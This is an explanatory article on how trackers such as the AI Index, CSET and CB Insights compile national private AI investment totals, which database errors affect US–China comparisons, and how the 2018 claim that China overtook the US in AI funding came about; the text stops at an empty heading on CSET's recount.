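# How Reliable Are Private Investment Figures in Arguments About the AI Race?

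## How a database turns funding rounds into a national AI total

Private investment in artificial intelligence is the money outside investors pay for shares in AI companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. It does not include government grants or what a company spends from its own income. Several organisations add up this money by country and year, and politicians, journalists and researchers often cite the totals as evidence of which country is ahead in AI.

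The best-known totals come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The United Kingdom came third with $5.9 billion.

Private AI investment figures come from commercial databases, not official statistics. Companies such as Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights collect news of startup funding and sell access to it. Trackers are organisations that turn this data into an AI total. Some use their own database and others license one. Stanford HAI gets its figures from Quid, a data analytics company that draws on two other companies' databases. Every total is built from funding rounds, which are individual occasions when a private company sells shares to investors.

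### One round, step by step

Qinghe Routing, an invented company headquartered in Hangzhou, writes software that plans lorry journeys. In December 2025 it sells shares to three investors for 210 million yuan, about $30 million.

Somebody at the database company first has to find out about the sale, usually from press releases, news stories, official filings or investors' reports. *Beyond Silicon Valley*, a report on American startup funding, also uses such documents to classify rounds. It counts a round as "seed", the earliest kind, if the investors or the press release call it that, or if it is a company's first round in a government filing and is below $500,000. If Qinghe, its investors and the local press all keep quiet, the database has no entry for the sale and no tracker counts the $30 million.

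If the news does get out, an analyst or a program creates a record. For example, CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) lists a $719 million Series B (an early-to-middle stage of funding) for StepFun, a Chinese developer of AI models. The record gives the date as 26 January 2026, the country as China and the sector as "Internet", and includes Tencent among the investors. It does not identify StepFun as an AI company. CB Insights files StepFun under "Internet Software & Services", along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

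So the tracker needs a separate rule for deciding which companies get the AI label, and these rules differ a good deal between trackers. Quid searches company descriptions and websites for the keywords "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", as Stanford HAI explains in the report's appendix. CB Insights uses judgement instead. Its *State of CVC* (2025) defines AI companies as those that develop core AI technology or make AI a central part of their products. PitchBook's *Q1 2025 AI & ML VC Trends* (2025) includes chips and autonomous machines in the category as well as software.

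Qinghe may pass one of these tests and fail another. Quid's search finds it if its website advertises "AI-powered route planning" but misses it if the website mentions only "logistics software", even if the code is the same. The label also applies to the whole company, so a lorry maker with one small machine learning team has either all of its funding rounds counted in full or none of them.

Next the record needs an amount. If Qinghe announces the 210 million yuan, that is a disclosed amount, and someone converts it into dollars. If it names the investors but gives no sum, some trackers enter an imputed amount, estimated from what similar companies raised, while others leave the field empty.

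Databases usually date a funding round by the day it was announced. The *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, a public dashboard from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows this rule. If Qinghe's investors pay half in December and half the following summer, all $30 million still counts toward 2025.

A funding round is normally assigned to the country where the company has its headquarters. If Qinghe moves its head office to Singapore before the sale, Singapore gets the $30 million, although the programmers are still in Hangzhou. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* warns that this rule may overlook cross-border company structures. The investors' home countries make no difference, so a national total shows little about whose money was invested. MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's $122 billion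 round of February 2026, and CB Insights puts the whole sum under the United States. Sorting the money by investors' country would be difficult. The documentation of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country Activity Tracker* (the current version of CSET's dashboard) explains that most rounds combine several investors and that the parties rarely disclose what each one paid.

### The sum and its five errors

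Once every round has these entries, the total is simple arithmetic:

*Total for a country in a year = the sum, over all recorded rounds, of (AI label × amount × country × year)*

The amount is in dollars. The other three factors are each 1 or 0. One is 1 if the company counts as AI, another if its headquarters are in the country in question, and the third if the round falls in the year in question. If any of them is 0, the round is left out of the total. Any part of the formula can be wrong, and errors in different parts have different effects.

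*Missing rounds.* The total includes only the rounds a database has recorded. The share of actual rounds it contains is its coverage, and poor coverage can only lower the total. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the dataset behind the dashboard, relies on Crunchbase, and its documentation describes gaps in Crunchbase "especially for companies with a lower public profile". CSET adds that it has little visibility into how Crunchbase collects its data.

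Wrong labels can raise or lower a national AI total, because a loose rule lets in firms that merely mention AI and a strict one drops firms that use it heavily. The best direct evidence concerns China. Arnold, Boisson and colleagues (2021), in *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, trained language models to pick out organisations active in AI from 235,000 Chinese-language documents, and had Chinese-speaking annotators check a subsample. Of the 888 companies they identified, 857 (97 per cent) appeared in Crunchbase or in PEData, a Chinese counterpart, but only 184 (21 per cent) had an AI tag or an AI term in their description.

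The 21 per cent figure may be too low. When the researchers looked closely at 40 of the 704 unlabelled companies, they judged 28 to be Chinese companies with meaningful AI activity. If that proportion held for the rest, the databases had labelled about 27 per cent of the companies they should have. Several of the unlabelled firms were not ordinary startups, including the television maker Sichuan Changhong and the electric car company BAIC BJEV. Leaving such firms out may be right if the aim is to measure AI investment. The researchers counted companies, not dollars, so their results don't show how much money the labels missed. Arnold and colleagues expected the American data to be highly incomplete too, but had not tested it.

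A tracker can list a wrong amount for a funding round, or no amount, because the company exaggerated, a reporter confused the company's valuation with the sum it raised, or the tracker estimated an undisclosed amount badly or not at all.

*Wrong country.* This is the only error of the five that hits a comparison twice, because what one country loses another gains.

A database can record funding in the wrong year, either by counting it too early or by counting it all at once when it came in instalments. The cumulative total stays right, but the yearly figures are wrong.

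Databases also change after publication. Our World in Data's *Global total private investment in AI* (2025), which republishes the AI Index series, notes that Quid constantly adds companies and that this sometimes raises the reported investment for particular years. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* gives a similar warning about its own historical data. Each year's published version of a series is an edition, and a change in a given year's figure from one edition to a later one is a revision. A citation of a figure for 2022 is therefore incomplete unless it names the edition.

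### Which errors cancel in a comparison

Most arguments about an AI race rest on the ratio between two countries' investment totals, so the size of an error matters less than how it is distributed between them. Suppose investors actually put $100 billion into AI companies in country A and $20 billion into those in country B.

| What goes wrong | A, $bn | B, $bn | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 5.0 |
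| The database misses 30% of the money in both | 70 | 14 | 5.0 |
| It misses 30% in B only | 100 | 14 | 7.1 |
| It puts $5bn of B's money under A | 105 | 15 | 7.0 |
| It wrongly labels a $10bn round in A as AI | 110 | 20 | 5.5 |
| It wrongly labels a $10bn round in B as AI | 100 | 30 | 3.3 |

If both countries' totals are off by the same percentage, the ratio between them does not change, although the dollar gap does, shrinking from $80 billion to $56 billion in the second row. An error in only one country's total changes the ratio. The last two rows show that the same misjudged round distorts the smaller total far more. By the AI Index's figures for 2025, one wrong $5 billion round would change the American total by less than 2 per cent and the Chinese total by 40 per cent.

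For 2025, Stanford HAI gives a world total of $344.7 billion in private AI investment, while Crunchbase counted $211 billion, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026). Stanford's total is 63 per cent higher, but the American share is similar in both counts, at 83 per cent in Stanford's and 79 per cent in Crunchbase's.

China's share varies much more between databases. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank, reproduces an OECD count that puts venture capital in AI from 2012 to 2024 at $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, or 2.2 to 1. The AI Index's cumulative figures, excluding 2025 to match, are about $471 billion and $119 billion, or 3.9 to 1. The OECD's American figure is about a quarter higher than the AI Index's, and its Chinese figure is more than double. The two periods start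 a year apart, and venture capital is not quite the same as private investment, but neither difference would explain why the gap is so much larger for China. Either the OECD counts Chinese companies that are not really AI companies, or Quid misses Chinese money, or both.

To test a claim, we can ask how wrong a figure would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If the American figure is correct, American AI companies raised more private money than Chinese ones in 2025 unless Quid recorded only about 4 cents of every Chinese dollar. The claim that they raised more than ten times as much fails if the true Chinese total is a little over $28.6 billion, about 2.3 times the recorded one. The OECD and the AI Index disagree by roughly that factor over China's cumulative total, so the ranking is much more reliable than the tenfold claim.

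### How the main trackers differ

The table sets out the rules of three trackers whose figures often turn up in policy debate.

| Tracker | Data source | What counts as an AI company | Minimum size | Takeovers in the total? | Rounds with no disclosed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index (private investment) | Quid, which uses Capital IQ and fills gaps from Crunchbase | One of four AI phrases in its description or website | Over $1.5 million raised since 2013 | No | Count as zero |
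| CSET | Crunchbase | Any company that meets one of its tests, such as AI keywords or an AI tag | None | Yes | CSET imputes an amount, and also publishes a total without imputed amounts |
| CB Insights | Its own | AI is the core technology or central to the product | No $1.5 million floor | No | Apparently count as zero |

CSET uses the broadest definition of an AI company. Under its older rules, a company qualified if its Crunchbase description contained AI keywords, if it had Crunchbase's "artificial intelligence" tag (which is based on submissions from registered users), or if it had at least one AI publication or patent. The current version uses two criteria instead of three, and the Emerging Technology Observatory acknowledges that there is "no single objective definition" of an AI company.

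The AI Index's $1.5 million minimum matters little for investment totals. A thousand excluded companies with $1.5 million each would add $1.5 billion, less than half a per cent of the 2025 world total. The minimum matters far more for counts of companies, the other measure that the AI Index uses to rank countries. The chapter applies the minimum to money raised since 2013, while the appendix gives a window from 2015 to 2025.

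How trackers treat undisclosed amounts matters more, and for two of them we can work it out by division. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 funding events in 2025, 324 of them with no disclosed amount, and gives an average size of $66.5 million. Dividing its $344.7 billion total by the 5,181 events with an amount gives that average, so the other 324 add nothing to the total. CB Insights reports $470.2 billion of venture funding across all industries in 2025, from 33,532 deals with an average of $23.5 million. Those figures are consistent only if about two in five deals have no amount. For CSET's data, Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) also puts the undisclosed share at typically around 40 per cent.

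Only 6 per cent of the rounds in Quid's data have undisclosed amounts, probably because companies must have raised $1.5 million to be included. A company that never discloses an amount cannot be shown to meet that minimum, so Quid leaves out the company and all its rounds. If secrecy is more common in one country than in another, these omissions will not cancel out when the countries' totals are compared.

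Our World in Data converts both the AI Index and the CSET series into 2021 dollars to adjust for inflation. Its figures for recent years are therefore lower than those in the original reports, even though the underlying rounds are the same.

### Private investment and corporate investment

The AI Index prints two world totals for 2025, and they are easy to mix up. Private investment was $344.7 billion. Corporate investment was $581.7 billion, and it contains the first figure along with three other kinds of deal:

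- mergers and acquisitions, in which a buyer takes more than half of a company ($214.4 billion);
- minority stakes, in which a buyer takes less than half of the existing ownership;
- public offerings, in which a company sells shares on a stock exchange.

The last two together come to about $22.6 billion, so takeovers account for nearly all of the difference. Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor that publishes a guide to the report, complains that people constantly quote the $581.7 billion out of context. Anyone who divides America's $285.9 billion of private investment by this corporate total will conclude that the United States has 49 per cent of the world's private AI investment, when the AI Index's figure is 83 per cent.

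When investors buy new shares in a startup, the startup gets the cash and can hire people or rent computers with it, whereas in a takeover the cash goes to the previous owners. Because corporate investment includes both, it can count the same dollars twice. If a startup raises $5 billion and spends it on buying a rival, the total goes up by $10 billion. Private investment is therefore the better of the two measures of how much new money a country's AI developers have to spend.

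Trackers define even the narrower term, private investment, differently. Quid's definition of a private placement covers the sale of new debt as well as new shares, so some of the AI Index's private total may be lending. CSET excludes debt but includes takeovers in what it calls private-market investment. One large acquisition can therefore raise CSET's total for a country without changing the AI Index's private total.

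### What the totals leave out

All the trackers' private totals exclude government grants and what companies spend from their own funds on research, wages and equipment. They also exclude the money that listed companies raise on the stock market, so Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent are not counted as recipients.

The largest of these gaps is capital expenditure, a company's own spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Stanford HAI charts it separately and puts Google's alone at more than $150 billion in 2025. Not all of that went on AI, but it is more than half the size of private AI investment in the United States that year and twelve times the size of private AI investment in China. Our World in Data therefore warns, in its notes on the AI Index series, that the figures underestimate total spending on AI.

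Private investment totals include big technology companies' spending when they invest in funding rounds. Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares in the February 2026 round counts in full, but the cost of a data centre Amazon builds does not count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was among the investors in a $16 billion round in February 2026 for Waymo, the self-driving car company it controls. If Alphabet had paid Waymo's bills directly, no database of funding rounds would include that money. A country whose large firms develop AI in-house will therefore have a lower total than one whose large firms buy into startups, even if both spend the same.

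Public money raises a similar problem. Stanford HAI's private investment figures leave out government-backed finance such as China's guidance funds, which state bodies set up to invest in favoured industries. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The AI Index itself concludes that comparing private investment alone probably understates how much capital China is directing towards AI.

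## Databases checked against signed contracts

A signed financing contract lists the investors, the startup, the amount agreed and the date. Investors seldom let outsiders read these contracts, but a few researchers have obtained them or similar private records and looked up the same deals in commercial databases.

For *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?* (2002), Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg asked American venture capital firms for the paperwork on as many investments as they were willing to share. Thirteen firms supplied complete documents for 143 funding rounds in 98 companies. The rounds took place from 1986 to 1999, most of them between 1996 and 1998.

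The researchers then searched for each round in the two databases that academics relied on at the time. VentureXpert, from Venture Economics, collected its data mainly from venture capital firms, while VentureSource, from VentureOne, collected it mainly from the startups. An entry counted as a match if it named the same investor, gave an amount and was dated within four months of the contract.

| | Contracts | VentureXpert | VentureSource |
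|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 143 | 124 (87%) | 116 (81%) |
| Money committed | $1,142m | $801m (70%) | $889m (78%) |
| Rounds in California | 40 | 39 | 37 |
| Rounds elsewhere | 103 | 85 | 79 |
| Entries dated to the right month | – | 85 | 101 |
| Average error in the amount, up or down | – | 20% | 11% |

VentureXpert listed 87 per cent of the rounds but only 70 per cent of the money, even though it was more likely to list large rounds. Doubling a round's size multiplied its odds of being listed by about 2.6. The main reason for the missing money is that 23 of the contracts were milestone deals, in which investors pay part of the money at signing and the rest if the startup meets agreed targets. For a typical milestone deal, VentureXpert listed 45 per cent of the money promised, which was usually the first payment.

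VentureSource tended to record the full amount investors had committed, including instalments they had not yet paid. Its total of $889 million was therefore closer to the commitments, but it was also 3 per cent above the $859 million that companies had received at signing, because the fifth of rounds it missed nearly offset the unpaid instalments it counted.

For the median round, both databases had exactly the right amount. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the amounts were noisy but unbiased, meaning that they were too high about as often as too low. VentureSource's figures fit this well, with 14 entries clearly too low and 13 clearly too high. VentureXpert's fit less well, with 31 too low and 14 too high. Milestone deals account for about half of VentureXpert's low entries.

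These figures leave out one VentureXpert entry, which listed a round at more than 30 times its true size and which the researchers deleted as an obvious mistake. The average round in the sample was $8 million, so a thirtyfold error on a round of that size would have added about $240 million to a database total of $801 million. Someone compiling a national AI total has no contracts to check against and would have to spot such an entry by its size alone.

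The study's closest equivalent to a comparison between countries is its comparison of California with elsewhere. The contracts contained 39 Californian rounds for every 100 elsewhere. VentureXpert had 46 and VentureSource 47, so both overstated California's rounds relative to the rest by about a fifth. In VentureXpert the effect remained after the researchers allowed for size, industry and year. A Californian round had a 98.4 per cent chance of being listed, and any other round 89.5 per cent. In VentureSource the effect was not statistically significant, and Kaplan and colleagues treat that database as unbiased, but a sample of 143 rounds could easily fail to detect a moderate bias. The distortion arose even within a single country, with one language and one set of securities laws.

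### Two databases, the same companies

Kaplan and Lerner (2017), in *Venture Capital Data*, describe a follow-up by Maats and colleagues (2011), who started from 40 venture capital funds formed between 1993 and 2003. For 449 companies that appeared in both VentureXpert and VentureSource, VentureXpert listed 2,145 funding rounds and VentureSource listed 1,507. Their round counts matched for only 134 of the companies, and their investment totals were within $1 million of each other for 113.

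Maats and colleagues also compared individual rounds for 173 companies. VentureXpert had 857 rounds and VentureSource had 592. The two databases matched on the date, the amount, the number of investors and the company's valuation in only 13 cases.

VentureXpert had 42 per cent more rounds but only 18 per cent more investment per company ($52.0 million against $43.9 million), so the extra rounds must have been fairly small. Some may not have been separate rounds. In the 2002 study, VentureXpert had entered later instalments as new rounds in four of the seven milestone deals where the researchers could trace the money.

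Kaplan and Lerner nevertheless read the gap as better coverage, with good reason. Maats and colleagues got private records for two of the funds from an institution that had invested in them. VentureXpert was much better than VentureSource at including the companies those funds had backed.

Most of what VentureSource left out had failed. Kaplan and Lerner describe the omissions as "funds that failed", but they may mean companies, which are the subject of their previous sentence. Either way, the omission matters for a historical total, because leaving out a company also leaves out all its funding rounds. A country whose investment boom ended in many bankruptcies would seem to have had a smaller boom than it did. VentureXpert's mistake was less harmful. It classed under 10 per cent of investments as defunct when the true share was over 20 per cent, but its total still includes the money invested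 in defunct companies that it wrongly marked as active.

Kaplan and Lerner say the quality of both databases fell over the decade before they wrote. They list newer sources, including Capital IQ, PitchBook and Crunchbase, and warn that these "have not gotten the kind of scrutiny" the older two had received. AI investment totals now depend largely on the newer sources.

### Small rounds go missing first

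Retterath and Braun tested some of the newer databases in *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*. They compared eight databases with verified private information on 339 financing rounds, involving 396 investors and 108 companies, most of them European. The databases were more likely to include larger rounds and to give an amount for them. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and the most accurate data. That is reassuring about CSET's figures, which use Crunchbase, but Capital IQ, the main source for the AI Index, was not among the top three.

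Small rounds go missing partly because a startup may not announce its first funding, or may raise it without setting a share price. Databases often learn of such a deal only when the company raises money again, so a startup that closes before then may never appear. Hathaway (2019), in *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases*, measured the delay by comparing PitchBook's yearbooks from 2014 to 2018. One year after first publication, the number of angel and seed deals (the earliest kinds) had risen by 15 to 18 per cent, early-stage deals by 14 per cent and later-stage deals by about 11 per cent. After that, the counts changed by only a few per cent a year. These averages are rough because they come from only a few yearbooks and PitchBook was improving its data collection over the same period.

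The most recent check comes from Australia, where companies must notify the regulator when they issue shares. Techboard, a firm that collects data on Australian startups, tracks these notices for more than 8,300 companies. Techboard's *Unannounced investments in Australian Startup and Tech Companies 2025* estimates that about 1,100 of them received outside investment in 2025, and that only 361 of those had announced a deal. Techboard's *Artificial Intelligence funding data Review FY18 FY25* (2025) describes a similar check of financial technology companies, which found 143 unannounced deals and 83 announced ones. Techboard has been extending the method to AI companies.

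These are estimates, because a company can issue shares for other reasons, such as paying staff, and Techboard treats an issue only as a sign of a possible investment. Still, the announced proportion, one third, is far below the 81 to 87 per cent of rounds that the American databases contained in 2002. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Kaplan and colleagues studied companies backed by professional venture capital firms, and those firms chose which investments to disclose to the researchers. Techboard began with a list of startups, many of which may have raised money from friends or wealthy individuals.

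The announced Australian deals raised $5.2 billion, or nearly $14 million each. If the 739 companies that did not announce their deals raised $1 million apiece, the true total would be 14 per cent higher. They would need to have raised about $7 million each for the announced deals to be only half of the money. So a database can miss two thirds of the companies and still contain most of the dollars. Missing that many companies would make a count of newly funded AI companies far too low, because a company that raised $2 million counts as much as OpenAI.

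Even when all figures are in dollars, missing small rounds can distort a comparison between countries. Suppose a database records every round above $50 million but only half of the money in smaller ones. It would miss 5 per cent of the total for a country where large rounds supply 90 per cent of the investment, and 30 per cent for a country where they supply 40 per cent. The ratio of the first country's total to the second's would be more than a third too high, even though the database applies the same rule to every company.

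### When random errors average out

Errors in amounts behave differently from missing rounds. If they are independent of each other and as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel when someone adds up many rounds. The typical error of the total is

*σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)*

where σ is the typical percentage error in a single round and each *s* is one round's share of the total. If all *n* rounds are the same size, this comes to σ divided by the square root of *n*.

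The spread that Kaplan and colleagues report implies a σ of about 40 per cent for VentureXpert and 27 per cent for VentureSource. The AI Index's world total for 2025 includes 5,181 rounds with a known amount. If VentureXpert's σ applied to those rounds and they were all the same size, the total would typically be off by about half a per cent. If one round made up 40 per cent of the money and the rest were equal, the typical error would rise to 16 per cent, nearly all of it from the large round.

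Real investment is somewhere between these extremes. PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a report by PitchBook and the American venture capital association, found that a small number of deals accounted for much of the money invested in the United States in 2025. Reporters cover the largest rounds closely, so an error as large as the thirtyfold entry is unlikely to go uncorrected in those cases. It is harder to tell from a news story whether the announced sum has been paid or only promised.

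The formula doesn't apply to errors that all go in the same direction. Both American databases sometimes counted the same money twice, once in the original round and again as a new one, and adding more rounds would not cancel that out. The same is true of counting promised instalments as if investors had already paid them. Dates also err in one direction, toward being late. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which startups will raise money, uses Crunchbase dates and puts the legal close of a round one to three months before its announcement, so a round signed in November may count toward the following year.

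### How far the results carry over to AI and to China

Errors of this size would not overturn the American lead. The databases captured 70 to 78 per cent of the money recorded in the contracts. If Quid's data for 2025 contained every American dollar but only 70 per cent of the Chinese money, the American lead would fall from 23 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The lead would remain at least tenfold unless the data covered less than about 43 per cent of the Chinese money.

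Two papers give some reason to expect errors in that direction. *PHBench* describes Crunchbase as more complete for American companies with institutional investors. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) warns that American companies are over-represented in Crunchbase and that the quality of its records probably varies by country. Neither paper measures the bias, so they indicate its likely direction but not its size.

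Even in the United States, official records are too incomplete to verify the databases. Companies that sell shares privately usually rely on an exemption that requires them to file a short notice called Form D. *Strategic Regulatory Non-Disclosure* covers almost 40,000 American venture capital rounds, and companies filed no Form D for more than half of them. A researcher who treated the filings as a complete list would wrongly conclude that the databases had invented thousands of deals.

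A financing agreement fixes the price and number of shares, but it doesn't settle whether a database should label a maker of delivery robots an AI company. The studies that used private deal records tested amounts, dates, valuations and coverage. The best evidence on AI labels is still Arnold and colleagues' check of Chinese companies.

No study in this group had a Chinese sample. The 2002 contracts were American, and Retterath and Braun's companies were mostly European. Chinese startups often raise money from state-backed funds, and much of the news about them is in Chinese, so a database that includes 85 per cent of venture rounds in Boston or Chicago may include a much smaller share of those in Hefei. The 70 per cent used above comes from American data, and only a check on Chinese deals could show whether the true figure for China is above or below 43 per cent.

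## The 2018 report that China had overtaken the United States

In February 2018 CB Insights reported that China had passed the United States in AI startup funding for the first time. According to a summary in MIT Technology Review, AI startups worldwide raised $15.2 billion in 2017, of which Chinese companies took 48 per cent (about $7.3 billion) and American companies 38 per cent (about $5.8 billion).

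World funding for AI startups rose 141 per cent from 2016 to 2017, and China's share in 2016 was only 11.3 per cent, as Ouyang reported in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (2018), an article for the newspaper China Daily. Together with the 2017 figures, this implies that Chinese AI startups raised about $0.7 billion in 2016 and ten times as much a year later. China had only 9 per cent of the world's AI funding rounds in 2017, compared with 50 per cent for the United States, so the average Chinese round was about seven times the size of the average American one.

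### How the press repeated it

MIT Technology Review introduced the news with "So long, America" and called it a sign that the United States "could soon be left behind". China Daily described China as a future global leader in AI and mentioned the government's plan to lead the field by 2030. Both articles noted that the United States still had more AI startups, but their main point was that China had moved ahead.

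The Verge, a technology news site, was more careful, warning in an article reposted by Machine Learning Times that this was "not a straightforward victory" for China because its share of the deals was so small. By July, Axios (2018) was reporting a bigger figure, that two thirds of global AI investment went to China, citing a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

*Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*, Peng's article for the AI news site Synced, gives the world total in the CB Insights report as $12.5 billion, with the same shares of 48 and 38 per cent. MIT Technology Review and China Daily both give $15.2 billion, so Peng or an editor probably transposed the digits. The ranking is the same with either total. On $12.5 billion, China would have had $6.0 billion and the United States $4.8 billion.

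### Which rounds made up the Chinese total

Peng names five of the Chinese rounds. Three went to facial recognition companies: $460 million to Megvii (also known as Face++), $410 million to SenseTime and $375 million to CloudWalk. The chip designers Cambricon and Horizon Robotics raised $100 million each. The five rounds add up to $1.4 billion, a fifth of the Chinese total, so other companies raised about $5.9 billion.

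Even these well-known rounds are hard to assign to a single year. Synced (2018) describes Megvii's $460 million as $360 million raised in October 2017 plus an earlier $100 million in the same series. CB Insights (2017) had already listed a $100 million Series C for the company in the last quarter of 2016. If it also counted the full $460 million under 2017, it counted $100 million twice. It also listed a $120 million Series B for SenseTime in late 2016, which may overlap with the $410 million Series B that SenseTime announced in July 2017. Subtracting the full $220 million from China's 2017 total would still leave China $1.3 billion ahead of the United States.

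ByteDance is a much bigger problem. It owns Toutiao, an app that uses algorithms to choose news stories for each reader. *Venture Pulse Q3 2017* (2017), a quarterly report from the accounting firm KPMG, lists a $2 billion investment in Toutiao that quarter. That one round is larger than the $1.5 billion gap between the two countries. If CB Insights counted it, removing it puts the United States ahead, $5.8 billion to $5.3 billion.

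CB Insights probably counted the $2 billion. Two months before the report came out, it published its AI 100, a list of promising startups chosen from a larger pool of private AI companies. ByteDance was the best-funded company on the list, with $3.1 billion raised to date (TechNode, 2017). Its inclusion shows that CB Insights classed ByteDance as an AI company at the time, but does not prove that the $2 billion is in the 48 per cent. *These 100 Companies Are Leading the Way in A.I* (Rapp and O'Keefe, 2018) reproduced the list in Fortune, with "News & Media" as ByteDance's sector.

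ByteDance also fits the rule CB Insights was using. CB Insights' 2017 article on AI funding counted startups with AI as a core part of their products, including those that applied it to fields such as advertising and finance. The largest "AI" round of 2016 under this rule was $300 million for Gett, an Israeli ride-hailing app that used algorithms to dispatch cars. If Gett counts, there is little reason to leave out ByteDance, whose news app runs on recommendations.

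CB Insights also applied the rule loosely to American companies. Its AI 100 included the online lenders Affirm and Upstart, which had raised $525 million and $585 million. But no American company on the list had raised even a fifth as much as ByteDance, so the loose labeling added more to China's total in 2017.

ByteDance was not counted as an AI startup for long. In the next annual list, SenseTime and Megvii had the most funding of any AI startup, with $1.6 billion and $608 million, as Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. ByteDance had already raised about twice SenseTime's total, so it can't have been on that list. Gett was dropped from the AI figures too. A later CB Insights page on 2016 lists a $200 million round for the self-driving car company Zoox as the year's largest, and gives 698 deals where the first count had 658.

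CB Insights put Chinese funding in 2018 at $4.7 billion. That was about a third less than in 2017 if the 2017 figure includes ByteDance, and about a tenth less if it doesn't. If CB Insights counted ByteDance in 2017 but not in 2018, the fall looks much steeper than it was.

Other Chinese companies besides ByteDance could also claim to be in AI. In late 2017 the ride-hailing company Didi and the delivery platform Meituan raised $4 billion each, and the electric car maker Nio raised more than $1 billion. Xie wrote in *Venture capital investment in AI doubled to US$12 billion in 2017* that all three had some AI in their plans or products. CB Insights can't have counted both the Didi and Meituan rounds, because their combined $8 billion exceeds its total for China. A tracker with a broader definition of AI could have added $9 billion to China's total by including all three rounds.

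### Other counts of the same boom

ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018) seemed to confirm the result. ABI, a market research firm, put 2017 investment at $4.9 billion in China and $4.4 billion in the United States, out of a world total of $10.7 billion. China's total came from 19 deals and the American total from 155, so the average deal was worth about $258 million in China and about $28 million in the United States.

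China had so few deals that a small change can reverse the order. Removing two average deals from the 19 lowers China's total to $4.38 billion, just below the American total. Removing only ByteDance's $2 billion leaves China with $2.9 billion from 18 deals and puts the United States ahead by about 1.5 to 1. Adding or removing one average American deal would not change the ranking.

ABI named ByteDance as the best-funded Chinese AI startup, and ABI's total is hard to reach without the $2 billion. If the 19 deals included the five that Peng names, the other 14 must have raised $3.5 billion, an average of nearly $250 million each. Synced counted only five Chinese AI rounds above $150 million. Its total for Chinese AI startups from 2015 to 2017 was $4.8 billion, less than ABI reported for 2017 alone.

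CB Insights and ABI probably both relied on the same funding round, so their figures aren't two independent confirmations that China was ahead.

Chinese startup funding in general was concentrated that year. Li Jingwang, chief executive of the Chinese startup database IT Juzi, told TechNode (2017) that a small group of leading startups was getting more money while most were short of it.

IT Juzi and Tencent News had also published a comparison of the two countries. Borak's *China or America* reports that, in their figures from June 2017, American AI investment was 1.54 times China's and the United States had 1.82 times as many companies. This doesn't contradict CB Insights, because the figures seem to cover investment only up to that date. The ByteDance and SenseTime rounds and most of Megvii's came in the following months, so comparisons made in June and December could reasonably have had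 different leaders.

GlobalData, a data and analytics company, estimated that American startups took 64.1 per cent of the value of AI investment from 2014 to 2017 and Chinese startups took 14 per cent, according to AIwire (2019). This estimate is harder to reconcile with CB Insights' figures, which show China raising about $8 billion in 2016 and 2017 together. Even if China had raised nothing in 2014 and 2015, and the world total in each of those years had been as high as in 2016 (it was lower), China's share over the four years would have been about 23 per cent. The two firms must have recorded different funding rounds or classified different companies as AI companies.

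At the other extreme, the Tsinghua University study behind the two-thirds claim in Axios counted $27.7 billion for Chinese AI startups in 2017, or 70 per cent of the world total, from 369 deals. That is nearly four times CB Insights' figure for China and almost twice its figure for the whole world.

China Money Network (2018), which tracks Chinese startups, quoted the Tsinghua figure and warned about the data behind such counts. Within about a month in 2018, Tsinghua counted 1,011 AI companies in China and a Beijing city commission counted 4,040. China Money Network left Toutiao and Didi out of its own ranking because it included only companies with AI at their core. It also warned that Chinese companies "have a track record of exaggerating their financing levels", so some announced amounts may have been too high even for companies correctly classified as AI companies.

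Two of the trackers put the United States back in first place for 2018. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) reported $9.7 billion for the United States and $7.4 billion for China. CB Insights put the US share at 60 per cent and China's at 21 per cent, according to KrASIA's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*, an article republished from the South China Morning Post. AVCJ, a journal on Asian private equity, counted about $5 billion for China from 54 disclosed deals, and thought much of the growth since 2015 came from general technology companies rebranding themselves as AI. The same article quotes the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research body, which put China's 2018 total at $15.7 billion, 15 per cent ahead of the United States.

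| Who counted | Year | China, $bn | United States, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | 2017 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| ABI Research | 2017 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| CB Insights | 2018 | 4.7 | 13.3 |
| ABI Research | 2018 | 7.4 | 9.7 |
| AVCJ | 2018 | about 5 | no figure |
| Wuzhen Institute | 2018 | 15.7 | about 13.7 |

The highest American figure for 2018 is about 1.4 times the lowest, while the highest Chinese figure is more than three times the lowest. The trackers also disagree on whether Chinese funding rose or fell that year. ABI reports that it rose by 54 per cent, and CB Insights reports that it fell by about a third. According to Wuzhen, China first took the lead in 2018, the year in which the other two show it losing the lead.

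Counting only some companies can also put China ahead, even when the data are accurate. GlobalData's *China dominates list of top five VC funded AI companies in 2018* reports that three of the five best-funded AI companies that year were Chinese, and that they raised $3.1 billion, compared with $0.7 billion for the two American companies. Across the whole market, however, GlobalData estimated that the United States received 46.3 per cent of funding that year and China 32 per cent.

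### CSET's recount

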